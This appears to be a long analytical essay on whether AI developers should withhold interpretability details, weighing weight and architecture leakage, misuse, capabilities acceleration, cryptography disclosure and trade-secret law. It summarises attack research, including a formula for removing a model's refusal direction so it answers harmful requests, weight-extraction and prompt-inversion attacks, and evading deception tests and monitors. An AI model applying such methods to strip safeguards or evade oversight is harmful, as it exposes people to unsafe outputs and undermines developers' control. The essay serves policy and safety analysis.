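Ameisen and colleagues' estimates of Gemma 2 training costs can be used to calculate what the missing figure for Haiku would have revealed. The following reasoning is an inference, and Anthropic has not offered it as an explanation.

A cross-layer transcoder with F features has one detecting vector per feature, which makes F·d weights. Each feature also has a separate writing vector for its own layer and for every later one. Features in early layers have many of these and features in late layers have few, with an average of about L/2. The total is F·d·(1 + L/2) weights. At six operations per weight per token, the training cost is:

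C ≈ 6·T·F·d·(1 + L/2)

For Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues assumed 2 million features and 1 billion tokens. With d = 2,304 and L = 26, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and they reported 3.8 × 10²⁰. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the formula gives 7.1 × 10²¹, and they reported 6.9 × 10²¹. Both results are within about 3% of the reported figures.

Someone who knows the compute and the numbers of tokens and features can also run the calculation in reverse to solve for d·(1 + L/2). The compute reported for the 9B model gives about 76,700, close to the true value of 78,848.

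For Haiku, the feature count (30 million) and the token count (about 16 billion) are public. Dividing the missing compute figure by 6 × 16 billion × 30 million, or 2.88 × 10¹⁸, would give Haiku's d·(1 + L/2). With an invented figure of 2.88 × 10²³ operations, the result would be 100,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions would then need about 47 layers and, if it were dense, would have about 9 billion weights. A model with 8,192 dimensions would need about 22 layers and would have about 18 billion weights. The compute figure alone would thus narrow the size to within a factor of about two. Together with one feature vector, it would reveal both d and L.

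Reporting chip-hours instead of operations would do little to hide the architecture if the developer also stated how efficiently the chips ran. The Gemma estimates assume 50% efficiency, at which one H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a reader can convert between the two units. Rounding would hide much more. With a range such as "between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations", another laboratory would know roughly how much compute it needed, but d·(1 + L/2) would remain uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

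### Could activations expose the weights?

Everything so far concerns architecture. To expose the weights, interpretability material would have to show how a layer turns its input into its output. The strongest recent evidence that this can happen comes from Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. Using only the inputs and outputs of a complete transformer block, meaning one layer with its attention and feed-forward parts, they recovered weights that make the block behave identically. These may differ from the original weights, since some rearrangements of them have no effect on the output.

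The attack first estimates the combined effect of all the attention heads (the units that make up the attention part), then extracts the feed-forward part, then separates the individual heads, and finally adjusts everything together until the copy matches the block's outputs. For the largest block, which had 1,049,088 weights, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight. It can use fewer queries than there are weights because each answer contains 256 numbers. In BF16, a low-precision number format common in AI, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

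The conditions favored the attacker. The blocks were synthetic and had no positional encoding, the information about word order that language models normally use. The attacker knew the architecture, could input any vector within set limits, and received the raw output vector. Zheng and colleagues also describe a method from November 2026 that recovers small synthetic models with several layers, but its experiments used far higher numerical precision than production models do.

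Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked small trained image classifiers. They measured how the output of one feed-forward part curves as the input changes slightly. This curvature depends on the directions stored in the part's first weight matrix, and 8,193 queries were enough to recover those directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94 to the true ones, depending on the model. They then kept the recovered directions fixed, trained the remaining weights and put the copy into the original model. The patched model gave the same answer as the original more than 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack at first, but taking larger steps between inputs restored most of its accuracy.

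Hasan and Vassilev point out that their attack needs access to a block from inside the model, which a conventional interface does not provide. Customers can only send tokens, so they cannot make tiny changes to an internal vector and observe the effect. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason older weight-stealing methods failed on production language models. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) labels its experiments "assisted" extraction because some stages of its method use hidden activations, gradients and even the true weights of earlier layers. It adds that a copy can agree with the original on a test set without having recovered its weights, and that accurate fragments of the weights do not necessarily add up to a working copy.

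An outsider testing a causal claim needs access similar to what the attackers had, but far fewer queries. The Dallas experiments altered a handful of feature groups on one prompt. For a block with d dimensions, the curvature attack takes 2d² + 1 queries at each point it probes, which is 8,193 when d is 64 and about 134 million when d is 8,192. An interface that allowed a few thousand alterations, and returned text or feature strengths instead of raw vectors, would be enough to test the claim but not to carry out the attack.

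### Archives of activations

A developer could also publish a file of activations recorded on a fixed set of texts. Its readers cannot choose the inputs, which makes the attacks above much harder. The amount of data then matters, because a file cannot determine more weights than it has numbers. This limit is also an inference. In the dense model with 8,192 dimensions and 80 layers, activations for 1,000 tokens at one layer come to 8.2 million numbers, or about 0.013% of the number of weights. A file covering all 80 layers would have as many numbers as the model has weights after about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

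Reaching that point would not give anyone the weights, because published activations are rounded and ordinary text leaves some directions nearly unused. However, someone with activations for many millions of tokens could train an imitation layer by layer, with a known target for each layer, instead of working backwards from the final answer. Richer training signals help imitators. *Gemma 2* reports that a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after ordinary training and 67.7 when it learned from a larger model's output probabilities. Activations from every layer would presumably help at least as much as probabilities do.

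Activations also expose the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovered 20-token prompts without error from the hidden states of a single layer of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, and concluded that these states are as sensitive as the text itself. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered much longer sensitive prompts, of up to 4,112 tokens, and some of its attacks were designed for people without the model's weights. Outputs are much safer. According to *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), no earlier method could reliably reconstruct an input from a model's output, even for small models.

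The risk that someone could recover text from activations is a good reason not to publish activations from customers' conversations or confidential instructions. That reason doesn't apply when the text is already public. Lindsey and colleagues note that the sample texts in their Haiku study come from open datasets, so recovering them would reveal nothing new.

### Dictionaries and transcoders

Full autoencoders and transcoders are very large files, but their size is a poor guide to what they reveal about a model. The Gemma 2 2B transcoder whose resource needs Ameisen and colleagues estimated would have about 64 billion weights by the formula above, about 25 times as many as Gemma itself.

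An autoencoder covers only one layer, so nobody can run it to produce text. Someone who has the autoencoder but not the model has no activations to apply it to. The autoencoder would reveal the model's hidden dimension, d, exactly, along with a detailed catalogue of concepts, but almost none of the model's computation. Withholding the Sonnet autoencoders therefore protected the model's hidden dimension much more than its weights.

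Ameisen and colleagues train transcoders to imitate a model's feed-forward parts, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard dense model (8d² of every 12d²). A full set of transcoders, covering every layer, would reveal both d and L and provide a working approximation of those parts. It would not provide a complete model, because the replacement model uses the original's attention layers.

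The approximation is also imperfect. The 50% match on the 18-layer model comes from a test that excluded tokens the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. A well-funded imitator could try to train new attention layers around the transcoders. None of the extraction studies above attempted this, so their results don't show how much of the original training cost it would save. Because the loss is so large and uncertain, it is reasonable to withhold the complete set.

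### Items ranked by what they leak

| Leakage | Item | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts tried, success rates, rules for choosing examples, catch rates of tests | Nothing about architecture or weights |
| Slight | Feature labels and activation strengths on public text | How the model splits some words into tokens |
| Slight | Position of a layer as a fraction; graphs without layer numbers | A hint about the number of layers, or a minimum |
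| Slight | Training cost to within a factor of a hundred | A very wide range of possible sizes |
| Moderate | One feature vector, or angles between more than d features | Exact hidden dimension |
| Moderate | Exact training cost of a transcoder, with feature and token counts | d·(1 + L/2), and so a rough size for a dense model |
| Moderate | Complete autoencoder for one layer | Exact hidden dimension and a catalogue of concepts |
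| Moderate, rising with use | Interface for reading and altering activations | Hidden dimension if it returns raw vectors; possibly weights after very many queries |
| Serious | Transcoders for every layer | Hidden dimension, number of layers, and an approximation of the feed-forward parts |
| Serious | Activations from every layer on millions of tokens | Hidden dimension, number of layers, and material for training a close imitation |

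Fear of leakage cannot justify withholding anything in the first row, which includes the denominators readers most need to judge published successes. The details in the middle rows would reveal a few numbers about the architecture, and whether those deserve protection depends mostly on how valuable they are to competitors. Only the details in the last two rows, and an interface without usage limits, come close to revealing the weights.

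Developers also have to consider what details reveal in combination. Haiku's hidden dimension and the exact amount of compute used for its transcoder would each be a moderate disclosure, but someone who had both could work out how many layers the model has.

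## Could publishing interpretability details help misuse or speed up AI capabilities?

Anthropic called Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary partly for safety reasons, but did not specify the danger. Publishing a detail might help someone get harmful output from a model, or help developers build more capable models before anyone knows how to make them safe. Some details carry only one of these risks, so the arguments about misuse and capabilities need to be considered separately.

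*Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a *data hazard*, because an attacker may lack exactly that data. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that helps an attacker even without details. An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to facts that are already available shows attackers where to look. In interpretability, the numbers in a feature vector would be data, and the discovery that a model's refusals depend on such a vector is an idea.

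*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. It argues that this depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, and on whether defenders can find an effective fix and spread it. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because the maker can send every user a patch. The paper warns that this may not carry over to AI, since many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, whose weaknesses are hard to fix quickly.

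### The refusal direction

The best-known interpretability finding with an obvious misuse concerns refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in the open models they studied it depended largely on one direction in activation space. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a vector r, which they removed from every activation x:

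x′ = x − (r·x)·r

The product r·x measures how far x points along r, so x′ is the activation with its component along r removed. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a standard test set. With that component removed, they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different directions. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features common to all kinds, and others that shaped the style of each. When they removed a direction, other components of refusal remained.

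*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two more corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack suppresses its refusal. Defenders can use that result too, because it suggests where to look for signs of an attack.

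To apply the formula, an attacker must read the activation x and replace it with x′, and customers of a closed model can do neither. If Anthropic published a refusal vector for Claude, customers would have no way to subtract it from the model's activations. The number of entries in the vector would reveal the model's hidden dimension, but that architectural detail does not help anyone misuse the model.

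If the weights leaked, a thief could use the vector. But the thief could also compute it from a few hundred prompts or retrain the model to stop refusing, so having the vector in advance would save only a little work.

An interface that lets outsiders alter activations is a more serious risk. Researchers need this access to check causal claims, but a malicious user could use it to switch off the model's refusals. They might not even need a published vector, since the interface could help them find one. Withholding the vector is therefore a poor substitute for vetting users and limiting what they can change.

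Attackers might also use a refusal direction to search for wording that gets past a model's refusals. That search requires a model whose activations they can read, such as an open model, so a vector from a closed model would not be enough on its own.

### Would a closed model's vector work on open models?

Publication could do wider harm if a vector from a closed model also worked on open ones, which anyone can alter. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transferred a refusal-removing vector between models of different sizes. The researchers recorded activations on 128 ordinary and 128 harmful instructions, then trained a map from one model's activation space to the other's. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for harmlessness. The transferred vector had the same effect as one computed in the target model, although each point in that comparison averaged only 15 samples.

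*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors for reducing toxic language can transfer between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families when the models' last-layer matrices have a similar geometry. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that one open model may share representations of refusal between English and Chinese, so a single vector could affect refusal in both languages.

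These results give closed developers little reason to hide a vector. To move one between models by either method, an attacker would also need the closed model's activations on known prompts or its last-layer matrix. The matrix that Carlini and colleagues could extract through OpenAI's API would probably not be enough on its own (an inference), because they recovered it only up to an unknown transformation, and the published vector would be in the original coordinates. Someone who has an open model can also compute its refusal direction directly, so they would not need Claude's.

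### Features for dangerous topics

Anthropic has already published research in which Templeton and colleagues reported features in Sonnet related to producing bioweapons, backdoors in code, deception, and power-seeking. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

An attacker learns little from a label such as "bioweapons", because they would already assume that the model has some representation of the topic. The example passages need more care because they could contain working instructions for a weapon, which are dangerous wherever they appear. A developer can remove such a passage and note the removal. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they displayed from the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly, so a reader could still judge the label if one passage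 were removed.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for details of internal monitors that a developer is running, because the people a monitor is meant to catch could use those details to evade it.

### Does interpretability research make models more capable?

Some safety researchers worry that interpretability research could speed up AI capabilities, because people who understand how a machine works can often improve it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) describes three ways that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps of a model's computation, could do this. A finding might itself be an improvement, it might inspire one, or engineers might use interpretability tools to learn sooner whether a change in training had worked.

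Hobbhahn and Chan also gave reasons to publish. More people can build on published work, newcomers discover the field, and outsiders can correct mistakes. Researchers also check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. They recommended first showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group, and publishing the rest widely. In their view, new insights into how networks function carry the most risk, detection methods carry less, and another example of a circuit carries very little. By that standard, the Dallas circuit was safe to publish, while a new method such as the cross-layer transcoder deserved more thought.

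Once a test for deception is public, developers might train models against it until the models pass, without making them honest. This risk is a reason to keep some tests private, but it doesn't justify hiding how often those tests catch a model that is known to deceive.

Their main evidence that interpretability findings can inspire new designs came from *induction heads*, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Two capabilities papers named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. The most discussed case was H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), an architecture that replaces most of a model's attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Its designers used small tasks modelled on induction heads to find out what earlier architectures of that type could not do.

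A commenter, apparently Chan, argued on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, that interpretability's effects on capabilities had been small. The commenter knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. But the commenter added that few advances of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

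H3's later history makes this reply less reassuring. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, an architecture that developed H3's design further, and AI21 and Nvidia have since released large models that mix Mamba layers with ordinary attention. It is hard to estimate how much interpretability contributed to this progress. It gave the H3 designers a useful test, but they might have found the same weakness another way.

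Research on attention is further evidence that interpretability work can improve AI capabilities. An *attention sink* is a token, often the first in a text, that receives a large share of a model's attention although it carries little meaning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits the long study of attention sinks and unusually large activations with "numerous fundamental improvements". One is used at production scale in gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Their attention heads have a learned term that lets them attend to nothing. Potts acknowledges that much of this research was informal and unlike the field's typical structured analysis, but he still counts it as interpretability.

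Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether knowledge that makes models safer can be separated from knowledge that makes them more capable. One argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publication helps the smaller field more. Another replied that the two kinds of knowledge grow together, just as quantum mechanics can't be split into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. On that view, interpretability tools that are too weak to improve models are also too weak to make them safe, and the tools will become riskier to share as they get better. A third commenter argued that tools improve through use, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could look inside their models.

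The small past effect is therefore a weak guide to the future, and a developer could reasonably withhold a discovery that would clearly make training cheaper or models stronger. But most of the details that developers have left out of published papers are not discoveries of this kind. Engineers could use the findings about induction heads and attention sinks because those findings apply to many language models, whereas Haiku's layer count and Sonnet's hidden dimension each describe one product. A competitor might like to know these details but would not learn from them how to build a better model.

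If a developer is worried about speeding up AI capabilities, it would make more sense to delay a general interpretability method or circulate it privately than to publish it and hide the model's size, which probably couldn't speed up progress. Details of how a model was trained could, because others could copy a good training process, but they couldn't make similar use of the number of prompts behind a set of attribution graphs.

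One commenter made a similar distinction about physics. Physicists may have good reason to withhold a particular measurement that would help someone build an atomic bomb, as some did with measurements of graphite around 1940, but that does not mean they should stop publishing physics because someone might use it to build one.

### A comparison with cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

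Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms or say who had made it. The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

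Unlike a refusal vector for Claude, the withheld methods would be dangerous even in the hands of an attacker with no access to anything inside Anthropic or OpenAI, because systems that use the weak algorithms are all over the internet. The attack may still require rare skills or equipment. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to carry it out and described it as a matter for national security, so the likely attackers are those with the most resources.

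Secrecy also gives defenders time to adopt a fix that already exists. Standards for *post-quantum cryptography* rest on different mathematics and are not affected, but moving the world's systems to them takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself because other countries and laboratories may find the same things. Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

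Anthropic has not treated all its cryptographic findings this way. It matched secrecy to what each finding could do, and published three attacks that posed no practical threat. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. In November, the company found a theoretical attack on *lattice* cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared this work privately with several cryptographers before publishing it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries, found that the attack did not break any deployed standard in practice.

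The December announcement still has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that without the names of the algorithms, the public has to rely on rumours, and organisations may rush into expensive upgrades that disrupt important systems. Outsiders were already trying to work out the target from the algorithms that government guidance singled out. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because rivals learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Defenders needed the warning, so the risk was probably worth taking. But the joint statement sets no date or condition for releasing the methods, and a stated condition would have made the secrecy easier to defend.

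A cryptographic claim is sometimes much easier to check than a claim about a model's internals. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the discoverer of a complete attack that runs in a few hours can share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. The discoverer could even keep the code secret and demonstrate the attack by recovering a key chosen by a sceptic. Subtler attacks that only save some computation are harder to check, and may need a formal proof and experts who can confirm that it proves the right thing.

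There is no equally simple test for an attribution graph, because a model's answers do not show how it reached them. The closest equivalent is to test a method on models with deliberately planted traits, as in AuditBench. This could measure how well a secret method works without revealing it.

| Withheld item | What someone would still need to exploit it | What could end the need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
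| Attack on cryptography in use | Expertise and perhaps special resources | Replacement of the weak algorithms |
| Refusal vector for a closed model | The weights, or an interface that alters activations | Little need for secrecy on misuse grounds while that access is closed |
| Workings of a monitor in operation | Access to the model it watches | Replacement of the monitor |
| General discovery that improves training | The ability to train large models | Independent rediscovery |
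| Prompts tried and success rates | No plausible use for an attacker | No need for secrecy |

The closest match to the cryptography case would be if interpretability researchers found a serious flaw in a model already in use, such as a hidden trigger that made it ignore its safeguards. The developer would have good reason to keep the trigger secret until it had a fix. Fixing a closed model should take much less time than replacing cryptography across the internet, because the developer runs the model itself and can update it for all its customers at once, so the secrecy should be much shorter too. Once the flaw is gone, the developer can publish how it found the trigger and tested the repair. The decision is harder if open models have the same flaw, since nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

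The companies' statement was also a warning, and people who act on a mistaken warning mostly lose money and time. They would lose less than usual here, because Britain's agency already expected the most important systems to move to the new standards by the end of 2030. But when a developer withholds the evidence for its claim that a model is safe, and the claim is wrong, people can be exposed to a danger they were told was absent.

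## Do commercial secrecy and the cost of preparation justify holding results back?

Many of the details that developers leave out would neither expose a model's weights nor help anyone misuse it. A developer may still want to keep them from competitors, or may think they aren't worth preparing for publication. The commercial reason is easier to test, because trade-secret law already distinguishes business information that deserves protection from information that doesn't.

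### What makes something a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 sets the same basic conditions. Both laws allow rivals to discover a secret independently or by studying a product they have obtained lawfully.

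AI developers can usually show that they guard their information. They must also show that it is valuable because competitors don't know it, which is harder. The details omitted from interpretability papers vary widely in how well they meet this second condition.

A *training recipe* is clearly valuable to a rival. It consists of the mix of data, the order of the training stages and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Finding good settings can mean training many models that nobody will use, and a rival who knows the settings can skip that expense. In 2022, the research collective EleutherAI openly did this when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. It could not afford to search for settings at that size, so it used the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3 as a guide.

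The hidden dimension is a weaker candidate. Carlini and colleagues spent $200 to measure it for one OpenAI model, so it is hardly secret. Providers have since made the measurement harder, and their terms of use commonly forbid reverse engineering, so a court might still protect the number for a current model. Its value is doubtful, though, because a rival can copy a workable dimension from an open model. The number is worth more when combined with the number of layers and the training cost, because the three together could help a rival estimate how much the model costs to run, and so how far its developer could cut prices.

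A *feature dictionary* is the full set of features an autoencoder has learned, with their directions. Training one on a large model is expensive, but expense alone does not make something a trade secret. A rival could not apply Claude's dictionary directly to its own model, because the models use different coordinates. The rival might still learn something from features that reflect unusual training data or an unreleased product. The developer therefore has a plausible claim to protect the complete file, but almost no claim to protect a list of ordinary labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

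Whether commercial secrecy justifies withholding a failure rate depends on what failed. If a team tries four ways of training transcoders and three don't work, a rival who learned which three could avoid them. American lawyers call such knowledge *negative know-how*, and the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, accepts that it can be a trade secret. The share of prompts on which a finished method worked is much less useful to a rival. When Lindsey and colleagues disclosed that their method succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, competitors learned that it has limits but not how to overcome them.

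Developers have the weakest case for withholding unfavourable findings about their products. If a developer reports that its model tends to hide its mistakes, it may be embarrassed and lose customers. But those customers would leave because they knew more about the model, and no rival would have gained a technique. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. The Court explained that when disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the owner loses money because the product is worth less to consumers, and that this loss is not the taking of a trade secret.

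European law gives companies a slightly stronger argument for secrecy. The directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, for example by making the holder less able to compete. A company could try to argue that almost any bad news meets that description. But the binding definition still requires the information to be valuable because it is secret, and the directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. That exception would not always apply, since finding that a model hides mistakes does not necessarily show wrongdoing by its developer.

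A result can also contain both a finding and part of the training recipe. If the developer traced the hidden mistakes to one stage of training, it could report the behavior and how often it occurs without disclosing the details of that stage.

### How secret are architectural facts across the industry?

Anyone who downloads an open model gets its hidden dimension and number of layers, because the model won't run without them. Competitors can therefore look these up for many strong models. The developers of those models still choose how much to reveal about training.

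In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases, or groups of releases, from 17 model families against 24 requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scheme for rating developers' openness. The requirements cover matters such as where the training data came from, how the developer processed it and how much computing power training took. An AI model drafted the scores, and both researchers checked them against the documents.

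The average was 8.9 out of 24, and no release met every requirement. The 14 releases with substantial training code and data resources averaged 16.1. The other 27, which offered the weights but little of the development material, averaged 5.2, and the best scored 10. Only two of the 41 fully met the requirement on computing power for the final training run.

Newer releases often scored lower than their predecessors. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. The Chinese company DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on Llama 1 named the sources of its training data and gave the proportion from each, but the later reports that Islam and Zaman examined contain no equivalent list.

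These scores show that developers release a model's dimensions along with its weights but document little of the recipe, which suggests that the recipe is worth more to them. But there are other explanations. A hurried team may not write things down, and a company that names its data sources may invite copyright suits. Islam and Zaman warn that an unmet requirement does not prove deliberate withholding. The scores also don't show how secret the hidden dimensions of GPT or Claude are, since Islam and Zaman covered no closed models and did not score architecture. A company that gives away its weights has a different business from one that sells access, so it may care less about protecting its architecture.

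Developers have a believable but weak commercial reason to withhold a model's hidden dimension. That reason is usually enough, because readers seldom need the number to check a claim. It would not be enough if an important safety claim depended on the number and the developer refused to show it even to a confidential reviewer.

### When the law requires disclosure anyway

A company can have a duty to disclose even a genuine trade secret. American pesticide makers must submit health, safety and environmental data to the government before selling a product. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to publish most of this data, while keeping stronger protection for manufacturing processes. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, argued that publication would take its property without compensation.

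The Supreme Court agreed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property. However, it held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after the 1978 change, because the company had knowingly accepted the conditions in return for permission to sell. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data from those years could be a taking. Even for that data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block publication.

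Later decisions have limited governments' use of this reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the right to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their dangers. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the full ingredient lists of cigarette brands public. The lead opinion doubted that publishing complete lists would do much for public health.

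An AI developer resisting a disclosure law would compare its chatbot to raisins, while a regulator would compare it to a pesticide. The pesticide comparison seems better for models whose developers publish reports on whether the models could cause a catastrophe. It also suggests that a defensible duty to disclose would cover how often a safety test fails, which resembles data on a pesticide's side effects, but not a training recipe, which resembles the manufacturing process that Congress continued to protect.

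### xAI's challenge in California

American courts are now applying these principles to AI. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law does not cover interpretability findings, but the dispute over it depends on how specific a company must be when it says that disclosure would destroy a secret, and the same question matters for those findings.

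xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. Its motion to block the law stressed the time and money that developers spend on finding high-quality data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). On appeal, xAI has argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

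There is a good argument for commercial secrecy. If a company pays for a hundred experiments to find out which data helps, and a rival can read the results, the rival benefits without paying for the experiments and can charge less. Companies that expect this will pay for fewer experiments. Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy because a patent application has to describe the invention, and the owner would struggle to detect copying inside a rival's private training run.

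Suing after a leak is also difficult. In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that doubts it could win such a case has more reason to limit what it publishes.

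In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own secrets too general. xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. xAI had also published a limited summary the day after it sued, and said the summary revealed no trade secrets. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI have also published summaries.

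xAI came closer to winning on free speech. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this claim would succeed, partly because the evidence did not yet show whether California was asking for more than it needed. When the federal appeals court heard the case on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by November 28, and developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision would leave the constitutional questions open.

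Whatever the outcome, the March ruling sets a sensible standard for anyone who cites competition as a reason for secrecy. Citing "competitive reasons" for withholding a whole model's details would not meet it. A developer might meet it by saying that the number of layers would let rivals estimate its running costs, because a reader can judge whether that is true of the item and how much it matters.

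Critics reply that companies also use trade secrecy against people who are not competitors. In *Code of Silence* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. A parole board denied him release after COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers prison staff had entered, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the company kept the weighting of the answers secret. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that courts should not let companies withhold such evidence from criminal defendants. A court can give the defence the information and order it not to pass it on, which protects the company from its rivals.

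The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a broader version of this complaint in its brief supporting California. Its summary of the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), describes large technology companies as gatekeepers of information about how generative AI systems are built and how they work.

Doubting an attribution graph differs from Rodríguez's situation because nobody's freedom depends on the graph. The two become more alike when an agency relies on a developer's internal evidence to use a model in policing or welfare decisions. Wexler's remedy applies even where the comparison is weak, because competition is a reason to keep information from competitors, and developers already negotiate with outside evaluators over which secrets the evaluators may see.

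### Why mixed reasons need separating

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

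Competition and safety call for different kinds of secrecy. If the concern is competition, the developer can show the information to a university researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once the model is too old to interest rivals. If the concern is that the information could speed up dangerous capabilities, its age matters less, and the developer has to consider what each recipient could do with it. The number of layers in GPT-4 cannot have much commercial value more than three years after its release. A training method that rivals still had not discovered could remain sensitive for both reasons.

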